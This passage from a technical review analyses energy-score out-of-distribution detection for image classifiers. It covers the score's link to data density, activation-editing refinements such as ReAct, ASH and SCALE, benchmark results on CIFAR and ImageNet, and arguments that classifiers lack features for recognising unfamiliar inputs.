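Tian and colleagues also split the score into geometric parts. The largest logit minus the mean logit equals the length of the feature vector times a factor that depends on its direction and on the class weights. When the logits average zero, the energy score lies between this product and the product plus $\log K$. Longer feature vectors that point towards a class thus give a sharper posterior and a higher score. Tian and colleagues expect changes in an image's appearance to weaken the network's activations and shorten the vector. The energy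 score could plausibly respond to unfamiliar inputs in this way, but no theorem connects the length of the features to the density of the data.

Neural collapse shows how the implicit density can differ from the data density. In the fully collapsed state, the correct class has the same logit $c$ for every training image, and each of the other classes has the logit $-c/(K-1)$. All training images then have the same energy score, so the most typical dog photograph in the training set and the strangest one would receive the same implicit density, although the data density at the two could differ greatly. Real networks only approach this state, and new images still get varying scores. But the closer the training loss gets to its minimum, the less the implicit density distinguishes common training examples from rare ones.

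If the mean logit is not zero, the score has an additional term, $\bar w\cdot h(x)$. This could help a detector by accident, since $h(x)$ may well differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. But $\bar w$ comes from the initial weights, the optimiser and rounding errors, and cross-entropy does not push it in a direction that makes the term track the data density. With plain gradient descent, a different random start could reverse the term's sign.

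### The claim that energy is aligned with density

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* concludes that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". This claim, like the paper's phrase about linear alignment, is true by definition for the implicit density. Extending it to the density of the data requires assuming that the exponentials of the logits are proportional to the true joint densities of input and class, and a low cross-entropy loss can't support that assumption.

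The paper's argument against softmax confidence has a similar gap. The log of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels some of the difference that a detector needs. This may be a good practical reason to prefer the energy score, but it rests on an observation about the logits of typical networks and doesn't establish that either term follows the data density.

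One of the authors of that paper, Yixuan Li, later returned to the question with Jirayu Burapacheep in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, which states a premise that would close the gap. It rescales every feature vector to length one, so that the features lie on a sphere, and assumes that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the sphere:

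$$p(h|y)=C\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_y\cdot h}$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the central direction of class $y$, $\kappa$ sets how tightly the features cluster around it, and $C$ is a normalising constant. If all classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$, they also share the same $C$. The log-sum-exp of the logits $\kappa\,\mu_y\cdot h$ then equals the log density of the features plus a constant.

This derivation does connect the logits to a density, but it has two limits. First, the density is over features, and a network can map very different images to the same features. Second, the training loss still depends only on the posterior, so a low loss doesn't confirm that the features follow the assumed distribution. That assumption has to be tested separately, on the features themselves.

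### Does training raise the score on familiar inputs?

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a more direct argument for the second premise. It argues that cross-entropy training raises the logit of the correct class and that this logit dominates the log-sum-exp, so training raises the energy score of familiar inputs overall. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* makes the same argument for its own score. If the argument is right, training shapes the implicit density even though it isn't designed to.

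The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a single gradient step on the logits. With step size $\eta$, the correct logit rises by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and every other logit falls by $\eta p_k$. A small change in logit $k$ changes the log-sum-exp by $p_k$ times as much, so adding up the contributions gives

$$\Delta\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}\approx\eta\Big(p_y-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

For the cat photograph, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.51. If the label is "cat", the score rises by $0.155\,\eta$. If the label is "dog", it falls by $0.27\,\eta$, and if it is "horse", by $0.42\,\eta$. The step raises the score when the classifier is right, because the largest probability is never smaller than the sum of squares, but it can lower the score when the classifier is wrong. When the posterior is uniform, as it roughly is at the start of training, the change is zero for every label.

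Suppose the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that of all photographs with this posterior, 67% show cats, 24% dogs and 9% horses. The expected value of $p_y$ is then exactly $\sum_k p_k^2$, so the score's rises and falls cancel. The score rises on average only where the classifier gives the correct labels higher probabilities than an accurate classifier with the same confidence would.

This does happen on training data, since large networks can learn to label nearly all of it correctly, so the argument is right about the usual direction of change on training inputs. But a step on the logits doesn't change their average, so by the identity above, the entire rise comes from the KL term. The argument therefore shows that classifiers become more confident about their training examples. The direction also isn't guaranteed, because the offset can fall faster than the confidence rises,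 as in the rounding problem Liu and colleagues describe.

A larger problem is that the calculation says nothing about any other input. A density has to be high on the data relative to everywhere else, and a rise at the training points is no help if the score rises as much or more in empty regions. In practice the optimiser changes weights, which affect all inputs at once. For a step on the last-layer weights alone, using a training input $x$ with label $y$, the score at another input $x'$ changes by approximately

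$$\eta\,\big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\Big(p_y(x')-\sum_k p_k(x)\,p_k(x')\Big)$$

If the classifier confidently assigns $x'$ to class $y$, the second bracket is close to $1-p_y(x)$, which is positive. The score of $x'$ then rises if the two feature vectors overlap, whether $x'$ is another cat or an unfamiliar object that the network classifies as a cat. The score rises more when the feature vectors are longer. If the features of $x'$ are three times those of the cat photograph, its score rises about six times as much as the photograph's.

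Cross-entropy doesn't stop an ordinary network from assigning a higher implicit density to noisy images than to real ones, because it has no $\log Z$ term. Fitting a density by maximum likelihood adds that term to the loss, which penalizes high scores in regions without data because they increase $Z$.

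## The energy score as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs

An implicit density that models the data badly can still make a good detector, because a detector only has to score inputs from the training distribution higher than inputs from outside it. Experiments can measure this separation directly, regardless of how the score is interpreted.

### The algorithm

The detector needs a trained classifier, some familiar inputs that it did not train on, and one threshold.

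1. Run the classifier on the familiar inputs and compute the log-sum-exp of the logits for each.
2. Set the threshold so that 95% of these scores lie above it.
3. For each new input, compute the same score and flag the input if the score does not exceed the threshold.

Setting up the detector requires no unfamiliar inputs and no retraining, and the classifier already computes the logits. The CIFAR-10 image has an energy score of 11.19 and the house number has a score of 7.11, so any threshold between those values would accept the first and flag the second. A detector based on the largest softmax probability would need a threshold between 0.99 and 1.0 to do the same.

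*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* also tried raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 1,000, which made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. The mean logit probably explains this. When $T$ is large,

$$T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}\approx T\log K+\bar f(x)$$

so the score ranks inputs by their mean logit, which cross-entropy does not train.

### The 2020 experiment

The original test used a WideResNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier mislabelled 5.2% of new CIFAR-10 images. The out-of-distribution images came from six collections: one of textures, one of house numbers (SVHN) and four of scenes.

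| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, largest softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, largest softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

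The average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, while the average AUROC rose by only 0.01. On textures and house numbers the AUROC fell, so the older detector must have been better at some other thresholds.

The energy score probably improves FPR95 more than AUROC because it mainly helps with difficult familiar images. Suppose a three-class classifier outputs the logits 6, 6 and −12 for a familiar image of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, and 4, −2 and −2 for an unfamiliar object. The familiar image has the lower maximum softmax probability (0.50 versus 0.995) but the higher energy score (6.7 versus 4.0). Raising a few of the lowest-scoring familiar images in this way can improve FPR95 a lot and AUROC very little.

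Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized LSUN images from their benchmark because obvious artifacts make them too easy to detect. Leaving them out of the 2020 average changes little, and FPR95 still falls from 50.8% to 34.1%.

Detection was much worse when the familiar data were CIFAR-100. The energy score lowered FPR95 from 80.4% to 73.6% and raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.796, but it still missed almost three quarters of the unfamiliar images, which makes it a weak detector here.

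Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different convolutional network, a ResNet-18 trained three times on CIFAR-10. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.876 on near OOD images and 0.912 on far ones, against 0.880 and 0.907 for the largest softmax probability. These differences are about the same size as the variation between training runs.

They trained for 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.1. The conservation law of Kunin and colleagues implies that this schedule shrinks the average class vector to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial length. The mean logit was then practically the same for every image, so the energy score's results came from the posterior alone.

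### Three scores from the same logits

The largest logit can also serve as a detection score. The energy score exceeds it by $-\log p_{\max}(x)$, where $p_{\max}(x)$ is the largest softmax probability. This difference is zero when the classifier is certain and grows as it becomes less certain. With a largest logit of 5, for example, the energy score is 5.01 if the classifier is 99% confident and 5.69 if it is 50% confident. For a fixed largest logit, uncertainty therefore raises the energy score, while it lowers the largest-softmax score and does not affect the largest-logit score.

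Whether the bonus helps depends on the network. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compared the three scores on six ImageNet classifiers and six sets of unfamiliar images. These are the average FPR95 values:

| Classifier | Largest softmax | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
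| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 45.2% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Eva | 40.9% | 36.6% | 34.8% |

Each of the three scores performs best on at least one classifier. By AUROC, the energy score is the best on MobileNetV3 and the worst on all the other classifiers.

Shijo and colleagues attribute the variation to the logits below the largest. They sorted the thousand logits of each image and measured how well each rank, on its own, separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many ranks worked as well as the largest logit, but networks differed in which ranks worked and in whether familiar images had higher or lower logits at those ranks. In MobileNetV3, the lower-ranked logits tend to be higher for familiar images, so adding them to the score helps. In ResNet-50d they tend to be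 lower, which favours the softmax detector because that detector effectively subtracts them.

This is probably only part of the reason. A logit that is 10 below the largest contributes about 1/22,000 as much to the sum of exponentials, so the lowest-ranked logits have little effect on the energy score. The six networks also differ in size (5.5 million to 304 million parameters) and accuracy (77% to 89%) as well as architecture, and the comparison can't separate these influences.

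Shijo and colleagues used their finding to build a detector that adapts to each network. It makes artificial unfamiliar examples, partly by averaging pairs of training images from different classes. It then selects the 10% of ranks that best separate these examples from real training data, and adds or subtracts each one depending on its direction. Its average FPR95 was 47.8%, compared with 54.5% for the largest logit and 56.4% for the energy score.

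This improvement is awkward for the density interpretation. The implicit density counts every class positively, but the better detector subtracts some of the logits.

### Editing the activations first

Other refinements keep the energy formula but change the features that go into it. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) looked at the activations in the last layer before the logits of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For familiar images, the average activation was nearly the same in every unit. For unfamiliar images, it varied much more from unit to unit, and a few units had very high values. These high values can produce large logits and therefore a high energy score.

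Their remedy, ReAct, has three steps:

1. Collect activations on familiar images and find a high percentile, usually the 90th. Call this value $c$.
2. For each new image, replace every activation above $c$ with $c$.
3. Compute the logits and the energy score from the clipped activations.

On four sets of unfamiliar images, clipping lowered the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4% and raised AUROC from 0.862 to 0.930. The gain was largest on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4%, and smallest on textures, where it fell from 53.7% to 47.3%.

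Clipping activations at the 99th percentile gave an average FPR95 of 44.6%, and clipping at the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than not clipping at all. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th using images of random noise rather than the test sets. Clipping at the 90th lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original activations for classification and the clipped ones only for detection.

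Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the high activations. It rescales each unit using its mean and variance over the training data, and those statistics can be wrong for unfamiliar images. When they recomputed the statistics on a batch of unfamiliar images, the activations looked normal and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 0.900 to 0.996. Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because networks with other kinds of normalisation had similar activation patterns. Clipping also helped in one of these networks, lowering FPR95 from 50.3% to 26.8%.

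*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which removes most of an image's activations and adjusts the rest. One version keeps only the largest activations, divides the sum of all activations by the sum of those kept, and multiplies the kept activations by the exponential of this ratio. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced SCALE, which applies the same multiplier to all the activations and removes none.

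A made-up example with four units shows how the three methods work. Both images start with a total activation of 4.0, but in the unfamiliar image one unit accounts for most of it.

| Method | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReAct, clipping at 1.5 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ASH, keeping one unit | 28.2, 0, 0, 0 | 11.0, 0, 0, 0 |
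| SCALE | 28.2, 21.7, 19.5, 17.4 | 11.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 |

ReAct reduces the unfamiliar image's total to 2.1. ASH and SCALE multiply the familiar image's activations by 21.7 and the unfamiliar image's by only 3.2, because the largest activation makes up a smaller share of the familiar image's total. SCALE multiplies every logit, except for the constant the last layer adds to it, by the same positive number, so it has little effect on the predicted class.

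The success of these edits is evidence that a few overactive units made the original implicit density too high on many unfamiliar images, which made those images harder to detect. Each edit changes the implicit density without any new training, and on ResNet-50 the edited density separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the original.

The edits might bring the implicit density closer to the density of the data, but these experiments don't test that. They check whether unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones, not whether rare familiar images score lower than common ones. Clipping also improved the largest-softmax detector on ImageNet, from an AUROC of 0.820 to 0.871, slightly above the energy score without clipping. The largest softmax probability isn't a density, so clipping can improve detection even when the score isn't one.

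Sun and colleagues also use the common offset, though not under that name. Their mathematical explanation of ReAct assumes that the weights of each class add up to a positive number. They point out that adding a constant $a$ to every weight can ensure this without changing the class probabilities. It adds the same quantity to every logit:

$$f_k(x)\;\to\; f_k(x)+a\sum_i h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$. They report that adding such a constant and then clipping did help detection, although this doesn't isolate the effect of the constant. An engineer can thus choose a new implicit density after training, and would naturally pick whichever one detects best.

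### Current results on ImageNet

Older ImageNet results call for some caution because Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found severe problems in most of the OOD test sets used. In some of them, more than half the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's own classes. If half of a test set is actually in-distribution, even a perfect detector will accept about 95% of that half, so its FPR95 can't fall much below 47%. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it.

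The current OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet has two near-OOD sets: NINCO and SSB-hard, which covers 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet. Its far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is a varied collection of photographs.

*TriScore* (October 2026) reports results on this benchmark for two convolutional classifiers (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformer classifiers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Each cell gives the average AUROC on the near sets, then on the far sets.

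| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Largest logit | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| ReAct | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.88 |
| ASH | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.45 |
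| SCALE | 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.96 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

The energy score does well on RegNet. On ResNet-50, it beats the largest softmax probability only on far images, and on both transformers it does worse than that probability on both near and far images. The largest logit matches or beats the energy score in every case, to within rounding.

The edits depend on the network even more. ASH is close to the best detector on ResNet-50, no better than chance on ViT-B/16, and worse than chance on Swin-T. Similarly, Shijo and colleagues found that SCALE raised the energy score's FPR95 on EfficientNetV2 from 64% to 90%. The edits seem to exploit an activation pattern common in certain convolutional networks.

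*TriScore* also reports the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over the near and far groups. With the energy score, this false-alarm rate is 38% for RegNet, 53% for ResNet-50, 79% for Swin-T and 89% for ViT-B/16.

*TriScore* proposes a detector that combines the energy score with two other signals from the same network. One measures how easily a small change in the features would alter the predicted class. The other measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. The detector gives a signal more weight when its value is unusual for familiar images. On ordinary OOD images, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.83 across the four classifiers, compared with 0.81 for the energy score alone. Seven of the fifteen existing detectors in the comparison did better, and the best reached 0.87 by using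 the features of the training images.

The combination was more useful against adversarial images, which are familiar images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Averaged across ten kinds of attack on ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.55 and the combined detector 0.62. Against one repeated-step attack, the energy score's AUROC fell to 0.44, which means it tended to rate the altered images as more familiar than the originals. A plausible reason is that such attacks can push the logit of a wrong class very high, and the energy score rises with the largest logit. None of these attacks tried to fool the detector itself, and *TriScore* reports that the combined detector is not robust to attacks that do.

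### Training recipe and pretraining

A classifier's training can affect detection as much as the choice of detector. Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of data augmentation, in which training includes altered copies of the images. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of an image, raised ReAct's near AUROC on ResNet-50 from 0.77 to 0.80 and ASH's from 0.78 to 0.82, the best near result in their benchmark. Another augmentation, PixMix, lowered ASH's far AUROC from 0.96 to 0.92.

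Higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the RegMixup method raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% but lowered ASH's near AUROC from 0.82 to 0.79. The transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested were about five percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage in detection.

Pretraining on broader data looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with two others that had the same transformer architecture. One added a final layer, trained on ImageNet, to DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images. It was more accurate than the ordinary classifier and detected unfamiliar images better in every comparison. The other, CLIP, was trained on images paired with text. It did better on far images but had mixed results on near ones. These tests used the largest softmax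 probability and the largest logit, so they are only indirect evidence about the energy score.

Broader pretraining also complicates the density interpretation. An image from outside ImageNet's classes may resemble something in the pretraining data, so it is no longer obvious which data the implicit density should match.

### A classifier of apple leaves

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a specialised task. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to sort apple leaves into five classes: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. The dataset had 15,675 images, and the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 93%. The out-of-distribution images showed cars, textures and flowers.

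| Detector | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Energy | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Largest output after training with five yes-or-no outputs | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The energy score was close to chance at detecting cars and below chance on flowers. Its FPR95 was above 99% on both, so an alarm set to accept 95% of leaves would also accept almost every car and flower. Compared with softmax, its AUROC was 0.03 higher on cars, almost the same on textures and 0.01 lower on flowers. These figures don't support Shah's description of the energy score as a "meaningful improvement" over softmax.

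Shah reports the softmax detector's AUROC on flowers as 0.415 in the main results and 0.58 in a later comparison. One of the calculations may have reversed the ranking, which would explain why the two values add up to almost exactly 1. Both are fairly close to 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing.

The common offset can't be the main problem here, because the softmax detector failed in the same way and no offset can affect it. The classifier with five yes-or-no outputs was trained with a loss that does constrain the offset, since it scores each class separately and so changes when the same number is added to all the logits. Detection improved substantially with this classifier, without any unfamiliar training images. The improvement might be due to the offset or to other effects of the new loss, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them. Fine-tuning the original classifier with outlier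 images to separate the energies improved detection further, to an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three sets.

Shah also tried a detector that does not use the original classifier's logits. It measures the distance from an image's features to those of the five most similar training leaves. Its AUROC on flowers was 0.81. The unmodified network's features could therefore be used to distinguish many flowers from leaves, but the energy score did not reflect most of that information.

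## What a classifier has no reason to learn about unfamiliar inputs

The apple-leaf classifier was trained to tell five kinds of leaf apart. Nothing in that training required it to tell a leaf from a flower, so it is not very surprising that its logits did so poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that every classifier trained only on familiar data has this problem, and calls detection with such classifiers "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

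Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards features that separate the training classes from each other. It does not reward features that separate those classes from everything else.
2. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same features as a familiar one. Any score computed from the features, or from the logits, will then be the same for both.
3. Where the features do differ, the differences that matter depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up, and the training data contain no examples of those.
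4. The logits express uncertainty about the label, which is a different quantity from the probability that the input came from elsewhere.

This problem is separate from the common offset. Two inputs with identical features have identical logits and therefore the same implicit density, and adding an offset computed from those features cannot make their densities differ.

### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

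Suppose that a share $\pi$ of a system's inputs come from an unfamiliar source with density $q(x)$, and the rest come from the familiar source with density $p(x)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular input is unfamiliar:

$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\,|\,x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

The posterior $p(y|x)$ does not appear in this formula. A classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a dog rather than a cat doesn't determine whether the photograph is unfamiliar, although the two may be correlated in practice.

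Here are four made-up photographs for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, with energy scores that assume the logits average zero.

| Photograph | Source | Posterior (cat, dog, horse) | Largest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Familiar | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.08 |
| A cat next to a dog | Familiar | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.78 |
| A fox | Unfamiliar | 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.85 |
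| A teapot | Unfamiliar | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.11 |

A largest-softmax detector with a threshold of 0.6 would flag the cat next to the dog and accept the fox. An energy threshold of 1.5 would accept the cat next to the dog, because the classifier has at least ruled out a horse. But with either score, any threshold that flags the fox also flags the cat next to the dog.

Both kinds of error occur in real data. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick these out. Five networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. When the familiar images were all of this kind, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. (ImageNet-OOD contains images from ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet, whose classes don't overlap in meaning with the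 usual thousand.)

The opposite error occurred when LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained to distinguish cars from trucks, was shown dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, was often very confident about images from the "striped" category of the Textures set, and all the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing at detecting these images.

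Li and colleagues also ran 14 image models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The detector based on the largest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the largest logit, the entropy of the posterior and the energy score were all above 60%.

Their language experiment is harder to interpret. They used BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, poses the same task with the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a confident answer there may well be correct. The FPR95 on SNLI was 95% to 96%, the level of random guessing. QNLI, which comes from a question-answering data set, is a better test of unfamiliar content, and the FPR95 there was 83% to 88%.

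### When the features overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), reaching 95% accuracy. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. This method fits a bell curve to the features of each class, using the same shape for all classes, and measures how far an image's features are from the nearest centre relative to the spread. A larger distance marks the image as more unfamiliar. The AUROC on dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance, and a plot showed that the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats.

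A classifier trained to tell cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on fur and ears alone, which don't help tell a cat from a dog. This example is extreme, because a network with three very different classes needs few features. A network trained on ImageNet needs more, since it has to distinguish over a hundred breeds of dog.

Li and colleagues tested how well the features of ImageNet classifiers separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both kinds of features, which a real detector wouldn't have. They used features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, and tested the oracle on new images from the same sources. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder unfamiliar datasets.

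The oracle's shortfall is a useful estimate of the error that feature-based methods can't avoid, because a detector without access to unfamiliar examples would be unlikely to find a much better boundary by luck. It isn't a strict limit, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. A curved boundary, like those the Mahalanobis detector draws, might separate features that a flat one can't.

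Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, had used the same idea to test whether poor detection comes from the features or from the score computed from them, and found that both needed improvement. Garrepalli also gives an information-theoretic reason to expect weak features. Naming one of eight classes takes only three bits, so a classifier can discard nearly everything else about an image. Real classifiers evidently don't discard that much, or the oracle would have failed completely, but the training loss doesn't require them to keep the extra information.

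The other part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the shift. Li and colleagues pooled the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and found the directions in which they varied most. They kept whichever number of these directions worked best, between 32 and 256, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle.

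Choosing the directions requires the unfamiliar images, so an engineer couldn't do it in advance. In the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD also made detection significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Combining features with logits only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and the largest-softmax score on a common scale and added them. The sum helped some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining scores can help when one detects inputs that the other misses, but not when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

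### Ensembles and uncertainty about the model

A common proposal is to measure the model's own uncertainty, usually called epistemic uncertainty. One way is to train an ensemble of several networks and check whether they disagree. The hope is that they will agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere.

Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still appear. They tested this on a single linear layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from a ResNet-18's features, and they represented the uncertainty as a bell curve over the layer's possible weights. With more training data, the curve narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a layer with fixed weights.

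The objection is strongest for a model like this one, because enough data will determine the weights of a single layer. It is weaker for ensembles of whole networks, because many different networks can agree on every familiar image and still disagree elsewhere, and more familiar data may not remove that disagreement. But the disagreement is still about labels, so if every member confidently classifies the fox as a dog, the ensemble will accept it.

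### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors built on classifiers often work, even though classifiers have so little reason to learn about unfamiliar inputs. The leading explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which Garrepalli summarizes as saying that a detector based on the largest logit responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Training gives the network units that respond to wheels, fur or beaks. An object without any of these activates the units weakly, so its feature vector has a small norm and its logits are small.

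The decomposition of Tian and colleagues implies that a shorter feature vector also lowers the energy score when the logits average zero. The largest softmax probability can fall much less. For example, logits of 6, −3 and −3 give an energy score of 6.0 and a largest softmax probability of 0.9998. Halving the feature vector lowers the score to 3.0 but the probability only to 0.98. This could be one reason why the energy score sometimes outperforms the largest softmax probability.

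According to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), several researchers have found shorter feature vectors for unknown samples. Cross-entropy is a plausible cause, since the paper says it pushes the feature vectors of training images to become longer.

The hypothesis also predicts two kinds of mistake. A familiar animal half hidden behind a fence should cause a false alarm, because some of its usual features are missing. An unfamiliar object next to a familiar one should go unnoticed, because the familiar one still activates the usual features. A worrying example is a strange obstacle on a road among ordinary cars. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) similarly argues that anomaly detection methods that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose features are new.

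Unfamiliar objects that resemble a training class are also likely to go undetected. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently classifies an object from a new category as a similar category from its training data. The dogs that the three-class network classified as cats are an example.

### Where feature length fails

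Unfamiliar images do not always have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, contrary to the simplest version of the hypothesis. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared feature lengths in a range of ImageNet classifiers, some of which had extra pretraining. The vectors for NINCO, the hand-checked set of unfamiliar photographs, tended to be longer than those for ImageNet, but random noise and other artificial images tended to have short vectors. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks and very long training.

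The weak-activation explanation also fits poorly with the observation that led to ReAct, which was that a few units in a ResNet-50 responded unusually strongly to unfamiliar images. It therefore explains the easy cases better than it explains the natural photographs a deployed camera would produce.

An explanation that fits better is that unfamiliar inputs lack the right combination of features, rather than activation in general. A logit depends on the direction of the feature vector as well as its length. A photograph of an unfamiliar object could activate many units strongly, producing a long feature vector, and still have small logits because the combination matches none of the classes.

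Müller and Hein found good evidence that the direction of a feature vector matters. In a SwinV2 transformer, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58% on NINCO. It rated images with short feature vectors as familiar whatever their source, whereas the energy score tends to rate them as unfamiliar. Rescaling every feature vector to length one, leaving only direction, lowered the FPR95 to 31%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, the same change lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 53.0% for the energy score.

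The features often contain information that the energy score doesn't use. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, suggest that some of it is lost because a classifier learns small weights for features that don't help to separate its classes, which reduces their contribution to the logits. Some of those features would have helped to separate known classes from unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after this weighting, and they found that it needed both to perform well.

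### Does broad pretraining supply the missing features?

The most promising reply to Li and colleagues is that a network can learn features its final task doesn't need. If it first trains on a much larger collection of images, it may be able to tell dogs from cats even though its final classes are airplanes, cats and trucks.

Müller and Hein report results for several classifiers with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Each cell below gives the figure without pretraining, then with it. FPR95 is averaged over the same five sets.

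| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | FPR95, energy | FPR95, Mahalanobis with rescaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 85.5% / 87.6% | 70.8% / 27.2% | 37.5% / 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6% / 87.1% | 66.2% / 35.5% | 40.1% / 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1% / 86.7% | 82.3% / 54.7% | 46.7% / 32.5% |
| DeiT3-S | 83.4% / 84.8% | 54.0% / 53.3% | 46.5% / 42.4% |

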